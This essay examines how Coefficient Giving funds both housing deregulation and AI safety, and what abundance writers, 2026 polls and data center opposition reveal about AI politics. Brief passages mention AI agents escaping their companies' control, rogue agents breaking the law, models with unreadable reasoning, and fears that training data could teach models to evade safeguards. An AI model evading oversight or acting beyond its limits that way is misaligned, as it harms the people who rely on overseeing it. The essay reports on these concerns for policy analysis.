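The AI total for the first decade, from Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, is about 17 times the housing total. In 2025, technical AI safety alone received more than the minimum the abundance fund promised to spend in three years. But these sums don't measure spending on AI restriction. Technical grants pay for research on making models safer, which a company could use without any new law, and the $450 million includes research and policy. The public record is also incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder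 Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants because its author doesn't know the total of the non-public ones.

### How it chooses causes

Coefficient Giving judges a cause by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how many people or animals a problem affects, and how badly. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money already goes to it, since the first million dollars usually achieves more than the hundredth. Tractability is how much more progress a donor's money could buy.

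Housing did well on all three. Alex Armlovich, who runs the funder's housing grants, says in Clearer Thinking's *Why housing costs so much and what can be done about it* (2026) that academics put the damage from America's housing shortage in the trillions of dollars. Open Philanthropy's *Land Use Reform* described advocacy for the wider public as neglected, although developers already lobbied for their own projects. Reformers have since shown that they can change the rules. A grantee, Open New York, helped pass City of Yes, a 2024 zoning reform that New York's planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years.

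AI scored well on importance and neglectedness in 2015, when few philanthropists took the risks seriously, but it was less clear what money could achieve. In early 2025 the AI team decided that better models had made safety experiments easier and that researchers were mainly short of money and people. It increased its technical grants that year from $46 million to $157 million.

None of the three criteria concerns whether grantees want more rules or fewer. The funder also sees a similar problem in both fields, where people make decisions whose harms fall on others. Armlovich points out that a small city gets the traffic from new homes while most of the benefits go to the wider region, so it refuses too many homes. An AI company has the opposite incentive, because it gains immediately from a more powerful model while other people bear much of the risk. A funder could therefore want the state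 to overrule cities that block homes and to restrain companies that build AI too carelessly.

But a funder that uses these criteria to choose a problem must still decide which policies to support. A donor who thought AI rules would delay lifesaving medicines could also consider AI policy important, neglected and tractable, and pay people to oppose those rules. Coefficient Giving's method allows it to fund both housing deregulation and AI safety, but its decision to favor AI safety depends on a separate judgment about how dangerous AI is.

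That judgment can determine which grant looks better. In an invented example, a $1 million housing grant has a 5 percent chance of getting a law worth $1 billion annually passed a year earlier, for an expected benefit of $50 million. A $1 million AI grant reduces the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by one in a million, for an expected benefit of $100 million. The AI grant looks twice as good, but if it reduces the chance by only one in 10 million, the housing grant is five times better. Researchers can eventually count the homes that a law produced, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-million change in the risk of a disaster.

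Berger says his organization has historically tried to make the last dollar in each cause do roughly as much good as the last dollar in any other. It doesn't claim to calculate this for everything. When it can't measure the goal, as with catastrophic risk, it relies more on intermediate goals and staff judgment. This is sensible, but it makes the comparison least precise for one of the organization's largest causes.

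### Separate bets that now overlap

Coefficient Giving has mostly presented housing reform and AI safety as separate causes. Its *Abundance and Growth* page describes the fund's work on housing, energy and innovation without discussing limits on AI. The fund's team also published *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, which argues that slow approval processes do more harm when invention speeds up, but also that getting these processes right matters more in such periods. Opponents of AI restriction could cite the first point and supporters the second, but the team doesn't apply either to AI models.

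It does say that political fights over growth often set incumbents against challengers, such as a city's residents against people who want to move in. This fits housing better than AI, where the challengers include some of the richest companies in the world and nearly everyone else is an incumbent.

Berger's history is stronger evidence that the programs developed separately. While he worked on American policy and global health, he was "initially skeptical" that AI safety was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He changed his mind slowly, after several years of expecting AI progress to slow and watching it continue.

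The abundance fund and part of the AI program now have the same manager. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* announced on July 9, 2026, that Watney would oversee both American AI policy and the Abundance and Growth Fund. He came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank he co-founded with early support from Open Philanthropy. Separate teams still make the grants for international AI policy and technical safety research.

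In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney calls his new job "a broad remit, but a coherent one" because both subjects need capable institutions. He thinks a government that can respond quickly when AI reveals a weakness in its computer systems is also more likely to approve clinical trials and power lines sensibly. Mowshowitz similarly hopes that success with the Jones Act would help the country handle AI. But competent government would help with almost any policy, so the need for it doesn't explain why a funder should combine these two.

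Watney thinks voters and legislators may accept AI safety rules more readily as part of a program that also offers them visible benefits, such as faster drug approvals. He adds that housing, energy and permits could become the main obstacles to growth as AI makes software and analysis cheaper. Deregulating them would then matter more, even to people who want strict rules for AI models.

Watney takes catastrophic risk seriously but doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence. He says it is surprisingly hard to know which technical limits governments should enforce today. Two or three years ago, for example, AI safety researchers wanted to include alignment research in a model's training data so that the model would understand what people wanted. Many now want to leave it out because it may teach the model to evade safeguards. Watney would rather create independent auditors, an accident investigation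 board and a better-funded government testing center, which he estimates would need about $84 million a year. If the evidence becomes more worrying, he is prepared to endorse, within a couple of years, measures that would look radical now.

### Does shared funding mean coordinated influence?

Pirate Wires' accusation that effective altruists used YIMBY work to influence Wiener rests partly on this shared funding. Coefficient Giving says its grantees "led the charge" for SB 79, Wiener's law on housing near transit, and it also funded the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of SB 1047. Coefficient Giving has also paid for election work on housing in at least one state. Longterm Wiki's *Affordable Maryland* records a $500,000 contribution to a group that planned to support pro-housing candidates and oppose those who wanted to restrict building.

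The Institute for Progress is the clearest example of a grantee that works on both subjects. Watney managed its AI work, and Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy* shows that the abundance fund's director also used to work there. The two men now lead the abundance program, and the same funder helped start the institute. They probably share many assumptions, whether or not anyone gave them a common plan.

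But the early dates make it less likely that the grants were part of a plan to win politicians over on AI. The YIMBY grants began about seven years before Wiener published his first outline of an AI bill, and one of the people making the grants doubted that AI safety deserved so much attention. The descriptions of the CaRLA and Affordable Maryland grants are only about housing.

A housing or abundance grantee that campaigned against AI restrictions would be better evidence that the funder doesn't control what its grantees say. The Abundance Institute opposes such restrictions, but the 2025 announcement of the abundance fund doesn't list it as a grantee or identify any other grantee as an opponent. A grantee's silence on the issue is hard to interpret, because a group might avoid criticizing AI safety laws to protect its funding, or it may campaign for apartments and have no reason to discuss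 AI.

A grant shows that a funder thought some work was worth paying for, not that the grantee shares the funder's other views or that the funder approves of everything the grantee does later. The Future of Life Institute received its $1.2 million ten years before it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the grant is poor evidence that Coefficient Giving wants one. Repeated grants for general support are better evidence of shared views than a single project grant, because the group can spend the money as it likes and may come to depend on it. Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", but a group hoping for another grant has reason to avoid displeasing its funder even without instructions.

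Coordination is more plausible now that Watney oversees both the abundance fund and the grants for American AI policy. He writes that contacts and expertise from one policy area are often useful in another, especially between abundance and AI. A congressional aide who worked with a grantee on immigration might later help it with science funding, and someone who understands permits might also understand why data centers take so long to build. Critics can fairly call this a strategy for influence, though it is also ordinary lobbying practice and Watney describes it openly.

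### Political money in 2026

Two rival networks of political committees brought much larger sums into the argument. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with plans to spend more than $100 million on candidates who oppose most AI regulation. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* names its backers as Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. The super PAC's advocacy arm announced a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override stricter state rules.

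Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads the opposing network. In late 2025 he planned to raise about $50 million for candidates of both parties who support regulation, and hoped to eventually match Leading the Future. Gizmodo's article about the network mentions AI safety activists, donors loosely connected to effective altruism and people at Anthropic, but not Coefficient Giving.

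Anthropic became a major donor to Public First Action, the group in Carson's network that supported Wiener, though Gizmodo had expected money from Anthropic's executives and employees rather than the company. This put Anthropic on the opposite side from OpenAI's president over how to regulate their industry.

The cryptocurrency industry tried this approach in 2024, when its main super PAC spent $135 million, and later got the friendlier rules it wanted. The AI committees have gotten less for their money. Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, but Wiener won his own race. Crypto companies also faced no opposing network of this size, whereas AI money on one side may partly cancel out money on the other.

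Both networks choose candidates based on their views on AI. A politician with an excellent record on housing could therefore face millions of dollars in attack ads for supporting an AI safety law. The spending also makes it harder to argue that AI politics is neglected. By Coefficient Giving's own criteria, spending another million dollars on AI campaign ads should now look less attractive than it did in 2015, though this may not be true of technical research.

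### Philanthropy from AI-company wealth

AI companies may soon supply much more of the money for both causes. A Breakthrough Journal article cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who writes about philanthropy, that stock-market listings of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX could produce up to $100 billion for charity. The article calls this an increase of almost 20 percent in total American giving, but that figure compares a one-time sum with an annual one. If donors spent the money over ten years, it would raise annual giving by about 2 percent.

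Even a small share would transform the abundance movement, whose funding the article estimates at tens of millions of dollars a year. One percent of $100 billion is $1 billion, more than eight times the Abundance and Growth Fund's initial commitment. According to the article, people already sympathetic to abundance and progress are likely to control much of the new wealth.

Some funders are already acting on this expectation. In 2026, Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to global health programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects far more donations to such work. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds is betting that a lot of money will arrive before AI safety has enough organizations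 to use it.

Groups that accept this money may have a financial interest in the companies they want to regulate. For example, a think tank that kept a gift of $20 million in AI shares would lose $10 million if it helped persuade Congress to pass a pause that halved their price. Critics on the left say industry money already shapes the abundance movement, and such a gift would give them a more concrete example.

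The conflict of interest could also lead donors to support stricter rules. An Anthropic shareholder might support audits that the company can easily afford and a smaller competitor can't. Critics already accuse Anthropic of wanting rules for this reason. But the shareholder would probably lose a great deal from a ban on superintelligence. Groups that rely on such donors could therefore find it easier to support disclosure and audits than the strong form of the combined position.

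Coefficient Giving has a similar problem, because it funds work to study and reduce the dangers of AI while hoping the AI boom will bring it more donors. It also competes for staff with AI companies, where some of its employees could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety.

Publishing the names of donors and the conditions on their gifts, such as the restriction on Anthropic's donations to Public First Action, would help outsiders judge these conflicts. Selling donated shares immediately would remove a group's direct stake in the company, but the group would still have a reason to please the donor if it wanted another gift.

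## Abundance writers who call for limits on AI

Matthew Yglesias, who now writes the newsletter Slow Boring, published *The Rent Is Too Damn High*, a short book against zoning limits, in 2012, three years before Open Philanthropy began funding housing reform. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (September 14, 2026), he wants people to build AI more carefully to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

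Yglesias had already taken up AI safety in March 2021, when he invited the journalist Kelsey Piper onto *The Weeds*, a policy podcast, to explain why people should care about it. Soon afterwards he discussed it with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who was turning his attention to AI. Yglesias has talked regularly with people in the field ever since, and he recorded a podcast with Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the actor and effective altruist. He also tried to stop AI from taking over his newsletter, with mixed results. In February 2026 he said that AI progress was giving him writer's block, because he couldn't tell whether the world he was writing about would soon be unrecognizable. In *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession that A.I. Progress Is Giving Him Writer’s Block*, the economist Brad DeLong (2026) compared him to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't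 choose between two equal piles of hay. DeLong saw no evidence that AI was about to overturn society.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Yglesias wrote his September essay because the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic the week before. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

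In the rest of his thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon explained why he thought his colleagues carried on. He believed many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but were racing to be first because they didn't trust anyone else to be careful. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was hopeful that American labs could agree to slow down together, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, but he thought preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

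Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet.

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and received much less attention than Coxon. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions on its own, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's post has had more than 170 million views, and he gave interviews to CNN, CBS and Fox News. Understanding AI points out that Coxon spoke after a summer of news about AI companies struggling to control their agents, when many Americans were already annoyed about data centers. Mowshowitz thinks people had already begun admitting that they feared AI might kill everyone,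 and he says in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that Coxon led many more to do so.

### Why it changed Yglesias's mind about the moment

Yglesias didn't think much of the news at first because he had known for years that AI companies employed many people who thought their own work might kill everyone. He later decided that this familiarity had spoiled his news judgment. Most people assume that anyone who really believed AI was so dangerous would stop building it. When Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns about the risks, they suspect marketing, or a plan to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Coxon behaved as most people would expect a frightened person to behave. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* in November, the week of Anthropic's stock-market listing, that Coxon had since pledged to donate his equity. That makes the marketing theory harder to believe in his case,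 though his sincerity doesn't make him right about the danger.

Yglesias isn't sure that every worried employee should quit. He traces their reasons for staying back to 2015, when Google dominated AI research. Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit because they feared that a single profit-seeking company would own a powerful and dangerous technology. They planned to share their work openly, but people concerned with safety later preferred to test models in private before releasing them. Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests that the same reasoning still keeps people there. Each group thinks it is safer to build the technology itself than to leave it to a rival, and each new rival gives the others another reason to hurry.

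In the essay, Yglesias also defends the people who first worried about superintelligence. He says opponents of regulation tend to dismiss them as weirdos, and he agrees that they are eccentric, since only an eccentric would have devoted a career to the subject ten years ago. But many of them showed great foresight about technology and business and became very rich, so he thinks their eccentricity is a poor reason to ignore them.

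This defense proves less than he needs. Four days earlier, Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, had split the safety argument into the claim that AI will improve in a way that transforms the world and the claim that this has a real chance of causing human extinction. Safety advocates had given him good investment tips, such as buying shares in Nvidia, but those tips depended only on the first claim. An optimist about AI would have bought the same shares. Getting rich from AI is therefore evidence of good judgment about how powerful it would become, but little evidence about whether it will cause extinction.

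In the same article, a reader asked whether slowing AI would burst a bubble and ruin the economy. Yglesias replied that people who worry about this usually subtract data center construction from economic growth and assume everything else stays the same. If, to use invented numbers, the economy grows by 2 percent and data centers contribute half a percentage point, subtraction leaves 1.5 percent. But if other projects soon use four-fifths of the same workers, machines and money, growth falls only to 1.9 percent. An abundance supporter might hope that some of the electricians who build data centers would wire apartments instead, although a sudden crash in share prices could do harm before they found other work.

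Yglesias lists four aims in his September 14 essay, and explaining why he wants fewer limits on housing and more on AI is not among them. He says he isn't trying to convince skeptics of the danger. He wants to prevent a reckless rush toward self-improving AI, which a government could do without outlawing superintelligence forever, so his goal is narrower than the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. A senator raised a blunter version of the idea at a hearing on rogue AI around the start of October, asking whether lawmakers should simply make recursive self-improvement illegal, according to an observer quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

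### Kelsey Piper on superintelligence

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Piper argued in Vox for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity. She was a guest on Yglesias's podcast in 2021. In 2024 she reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. She now writes for The Argument, a liberal magazine started in 2025 by Jerusalem Demsas, a journalist known for her work on housing.

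Piper's clearest statement on AI limits is her 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the review, published in The Argument as *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she agrees with about half of the book. She readily accepts that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and she supports this with an example from her experience as a parent. Small children try to deceive one parent about what the other said, without realizing that their parents can text each other. She thinks people trying to trap a much more intelligent machine would also fail to plan around things they don't know about.

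Piper is less sure what such a machine would want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would almost certainly want something that killed everyone as a side effect. Piper was uncertain about this before she read their book and remained so afterwards. She also finds that they barely defend two assumptions: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions and has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

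Even so, one of her headings is "No one should be building superintelligence". She compares this to Microsoft running a nuclear weapons program, and says people wouldn't spend much time asking whether the company was exaggerating its progress. She says that if she were running for president in 2028, her message would be "No company has the right to hand over humanity's future to AIs."

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban, which governments would enforce by tracking every data center, much as treaties limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Piper doubts that the world would give up so much promised wealth without proof that superintelligence is possible, near and impossible to control. Her position therefore depends on having some warning, because the proof would come too late if a lab could reach superintelligence overnight by accident. She considers that scenario the weakest part of the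 argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Piper's comparison with nuclear weapons also implies the usual reason for treating AI differently from housing, the scale of the possible harm. People who think superintelligence is impossible won't find the comparison convincing, but she thinks trying to build it is outrageous even if the attempt might fail.

In replies to readers on The Argument, Piper called building superintelligence a "mindbogglingly bad idea" but guessed that it was a long way off. She expected GPT-6 and its competitors to be useful but fall well short of superintelligence. One reader asked why, if she believed this, she ever wrote about anything else. She answered that the country needs a working political system to deal with AI, so it is worth asking how people who want the future to go well can win elections. Mowshowitz hopes that repealing the Jones Act would help in a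 similar way.

### Noah Smith's fear of engineered viruses

The economist Noah Smith also favors building more, but he fears AI for a different reason. In August 2026 his newsletter, Noahpinion, ran Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* as a guest article. In his introduction, Smith said that he loves AI but sees a substantial chance that it will kill most people within a decade or two. He expects this to happen through AI helping someone design a supervirus. Nihilists and doomsday cults already exist, AI can already design viruses not found in nature, and in his view nobody knows which precautions would be enough. His worry is close to Michael Nielsen's about recipes for ruin, and it gives him a reason to restrict AI that doesn't apply to housing.

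He hadn't taken a side on "pacing", which means deliberately slowing AI development, so he gave the space to Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, the think tank that Caleb Watney co-founded. They examined an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. Fist and Khan warn that slowing down could delay new medicines and cheap robotic labor, two benefits that abundance supporters especially want. They therefore favor "low-regret" preparations, which would let governments slow automated AI research if it became dangerous but would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Their proposal is milder than what Coxon or Piper wants, since companies could carry on while the government prepared.

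By November 20, Smith was "increasingly skeptical" that people were having the right argument. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes two camps. Ramez Naam, one of Smith's guest writers, argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each improvement needs much more money and computing power than the last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Smith notes that outsiders can't see much of that data, so they have to guess how much to trust METR's conclusion.

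If Naam is right, the rush that Yglesias wants to prevent may be far away. That would do little to reduce the danger Smith described in August, because a cult would only need an AI good enough at biology, not one that could improve itself. Rules on automated AI research wouldn't address that danger, so reducing it would depend on biosecurity measures, such as better laboratory security, which Smith also mentioned.

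### Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson

Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* opens in an imagined 2050 where AI has made people so productive that they work far fewer hours. The book presents AI as one of the benefits of that future, alongside clean energy and plentiful housing.

Klein has since interviewed people with opposite views about the danger. Yudkowsky came on his podcast in October 2025, and Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, about a year later. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, Huang sees AI safety as an engineering problem and expects the labs to solve it, but becomes much stricter when he considers that they might fail, because he is used to selling chips that have to work every time. The interviews suggest that Klein takes the question seriously, but they don't commit him to a ban, an audit law or any other limit.

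Thompson asks whether AI is a "normal" technology. Even if it is, some limits could be justified, since governments responded to electricity with wiring codes and to cars with driving tests. Someone who considers AI entirely normal could therefore support a disclosure law like SB 53, though a ban on superintelligence would be much harder to justify.

### Changed views and closer attention

Coxon changed how much attention Yglesias gave to AI risk and how much he thought a columnist could achieve, but Yglesias already believed the danger was real. He had been discussing it for five years, and his writer's block came seven months before the resignation.

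Piper's views have also been fairly consistent. In December, Piper (2025) wrote in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* that AI "isn't going away or even slowing down". A few months earlier, she had said she expected models to keep improving without becoming superintelligent soon. Smith described the debate over an intelligence explosion in August without joining it, then criticized the debate in his November article.

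The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who is outside the abundance movement, is a clearer example of a writer who changed his mind. In his essay *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he describes what he got wrong about AI. He was very worried at first, then became more skeptical after using GPT-4 regularly and finding it a bad writer and thinker. Over the summer of 2026, AI solved some of the greatest open problems in mathematics, rogue AI agents broke the law, and companies began training models whose reasoning people couldn't read. Hoel now wants voters and their representatives to take control of AI from the companies immediately.

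His reasons came from what AI systems had done, and he could change his mind again if they stopped doing it. Yglesias was responding mostly to the public's reaction, which is a better reason to publish an essay than to revise an estimate of the risk. Counting both men as converts would overstate the evidence from September.

### What the public thought in autumn 2026

Surveys from that autumn suggest that most Americans wanted AI to slow down:

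| Finding | Share | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | Two thirds of Americans | Rodriguez, without naming a pollster |
| AI development should slow down or stop | Nearly 8 in 10 Americans | Polymarket, a betting site, citing a "new national poll" |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss in the next 5 to 10 years | 80% of voters | David Shor |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to be a possible threat to humanity's survival | 64% of voters | David Shor |

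The first figure comes from Rodriguez (2026), *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the others. Shor is a Democratic pollster. None of these reports gives a sample size or the full question wording, so they are better evidence of a general mood than of support for a particular law.

Shor's survival question asked how likely it was that AI "could pose a threat". A person who thinks the chance of extinction is 2 percent might reasonably answer "somewhat likely", because a 2 percent chance is still a threat, so the 64 percent can't all be counted as expecting a catastrophe. "Slowing or stopping" also groups people who want a six-month delay with people who want a permanent ban. Rodriguez says many people hear "slow down AI" and imagine someone switching off ChatGPT, when companies could stop building more powerful models and leave the current ones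 running. Some people who oppose a slowdown may therefore be objecting to a shutdown of current models, which nobody has proposed.

Shor also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action, even after the survey reminded people about competition with China, which is one of the most common arguments against slowing down AI.

Shor said AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Voters can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Mowshowitz doubts that the shift in opinion would be as large after adjusting for how little most people think about AI.

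Yudkowsky believes that moderate safety advocates lose support by warning that AI may end life on Earth and then asking only for voluntary audits. He thinks calling for a ban would be more popular. In her review, Piper said she had no idea whether he or the moderates were right. The later polls suggest that a slowdown is popular, but they don't compare support for a ban with support for audits, so they can't settle the disagreement.

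His approach has worked on at least one politician. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and Soares's book convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger, and Casar then sponsored the ban on superintelligence with Bernie Sanders. Soares says he planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came, wanting to know how much time they had. But the House began a seven-week break while Coxon's warning was still leading the news, and Understanding AI predicted that nobody would force the labs to change how they worked within the next few months.

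## Data centers and the left's case against the abundance movement

Much of the organized opposition to AI in 2026 targeted data centers, where companies train AI models and run them for customers. A large campus can cover 350 to more than 1,000 acres, and a typical data center uses as much power as 10,000 to 25,000 homes, according to the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy. Developers need land, power lines and fast permits, and abundance supporters want governments to make all three easier to get. But companies use some data centers to train the frontier models that AI safety advocates want to limit. A local planning board usually rules on a building's size, noise and power supply, and has no say over what the owner trains inside it.

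The fight has also given rural towns a reason to adopt zoning, which YIMBYs have spent years trying to loosen. *Live Free or Ban Data Centers* (Reason, 2026) describes Ohio communities that were considering zoning codes to keep data centers out. Nuisance and environmental laws gave them little help because an ordinary data center does few of the things those laws forbid. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors building data centers, their hum is louder than a library but quieter than a pickleball court, and a large one adds only about 50 permanent workers to local traffic. A zoning code lets officials reject a building without showing that it would harm anyone, and a town that adopts one to stop a data center can later use it to stop apartments.

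Data centers can also make it harder to build housing. The New Republic cites reports that their developers were bidding up land prices and so limiting the supply of homes.

### Local opposition in 2026

The most widely quoted counts come from a tracker run by an AI firm, 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects from January to March, roughly matching the whole of 2025. Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) report more of the tracker's figures:

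| | End of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active opposition groups | 396 | 833 | 843 |
| Projects blocked or delayed in the quarter | – | At least 75 | 45 |
| Value of those projects | – | About $130 billion | $68 billion |

The number of groups barely grew in the spring, and opponents disrupted 40 percent fewer projects. The movement may have peaked, or developers may have stopped proposing projects where they expected a fight. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) noted that governments from Alaska to Florida were imposing restrictions before anyone had proposed a data center, and a count of blocked projects leaves out any that were never proposed. The totals also combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, so they don't show how much computing power the country lost. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*,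 wrote that groups were opposing about 1,500 planned data centers, so the 75 projects in the first quarter would be about 5 percent of them.

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these limits were modest, such as a 180-day pause or a rule that applied only to sites using more than 25 megawatts. A Kansas measure was much stricter. It set a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

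Data center opponents won by large margins, but in a small and unusual group of places. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes on the local measures in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, 77 percent of them for restrictions. More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and a town without angry residents has little reason to hold such a vote. National polls also show opposition, however. Teirstein and Yoder cite a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed an AI data center in their area.

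Residents complain about data centers' effects on electricity bills, water supplies, noise and land, and about tax breaks for rich companies and the billionaires who run them. Whether the complaint about bills is justified depends on who pays for new equipment. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on power lines for one data center campus and recovers the money from a million households over 30 years. Each household pays $20 a year, before interest, for lines it doesn't need. If the campus pays for its own lines, the households pay nothing extra, and they may even save money if it also helps pay for the existing grid. The Louisiana utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for one project will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years, though it has a reason to advertise such savings. A state can also require developers to pay. Tom's Hardware reports that Virginia did this for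 transmission equipment that only one project needed, after residents' bills rose sharply.

Pollution gives residents better grounds for complaint than noise does, and the best-known case is xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to The New Republic, Elon Musk's company began operating there without going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, so even some city council members didn't know what was happening. Black-led groups in the city challenged the company, and Mother Jones traces much of the national movement to them. Tom's Hardware reports that xAI's second site, Colossus 2, ran on 59 gas turbines without permits and released thousands of tons of pollutants into predominantly Black communities in Mississippi.

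### Build, block or set conditions

People worried about AI risk have given three different answers to the question of what to do about data centers.

Some abundance supporters want to build data centers but regulate the AI models themselves. The Institute for Progress, Caleb Watney's former think tank, has called for gigawatt-scale clusters of AI computers, each needing as much energy as several nuclear power plants produce, and for much faster environmental permitting. The Revolving Door Project, a left-wing watchdog group, has collected these and other statements by abundance supporters, but it doesn't mention that Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the same think tank also want governments to prepare tools for slowing automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz would also regulate the training of dangerous models directly.

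This approach does not restrict the many data centers that never train a frontier model. Its weakness is that Congress could speed up permits this year and take another five years to pass a law on models. In the meantime, companies could train whatever they liked in the new data centers.

Others want to limit data centers because doing so might slow AI. Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in early 2026, several months before Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. The moratorium would halt new facilities for developing or running AI models at scale until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. The moratorium bill gained little support. This approach is appealing because outsiders can inspect a building more easily than they can find out what a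 company has learned about making AI more capable.

*NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed using local opposition to construction to restrain AI. One commenter asked what people who want to slow AI could learn from the NIMBY movement. Another thought using land-use rules against data centers seemed "rather silly". Restricting housing raises rents and drives out poor people, but rich people pay more and stay, and AI companies are very rich and could do the same. YIMBYs also have reason to dislike the plan because it would teach more people to use the methods of blocking construction that YIMBYs are trying to take away.

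The left is divided over data center moratoriums. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut that won't produce public control over how AI develops.

The remaining option is to approve data centers with conditions. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits, tax incentives and coordinated state support to developers that meet published standards. The state House voted 134–68 in June to write the standards into law, but the Senate hadn't acted by August, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott froze approvals for data centers that would connect to the grid until the state finished an audit.

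Pennsylvania's version should suit abundance supporters, because a developer can read the rules beforehand and knows what it will get for following them. But its standards concern infrastructure, so a company could meet all of them and still train a dangerous model. A state could add conditions on how companies use the computers. For example, Scott Wiener's vetoed bill would have made data centers check their customers' identities. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) suggests taxing AI computation so that companies pay more of the energy and environmental costs. A state that demands too much may lose the project to its neighbor, so Congress is better placed to set such conditions.

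### Andy Masley on why local opposition does little for safety

Andy Masley became known for correcting claims about AI's use of water and energy. He is part of the effective altruism movement and very worried about advanced AI, so readers often ask why he doesn't stay quiet and let angry residents slow the industry down. In a 2026 essay, Masley answers that the backlash is probably neutral for AI safety or somewhat harmful, though he stresses that he isn't very confident.

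Masley's main reason is that a rejected data center usually gets built somewhere else. Training centers need mostly power and empty land, and the United States has plenty of both. He expects all the country's data center buildings in 2028 to cover about as much ground as Disney World. When one county rejects a project, others often compete for it, and the big AI companies seem to spend little on fighting local opponents. He cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to 10 hours, even if none of the blocked data centers were built elsewhere.

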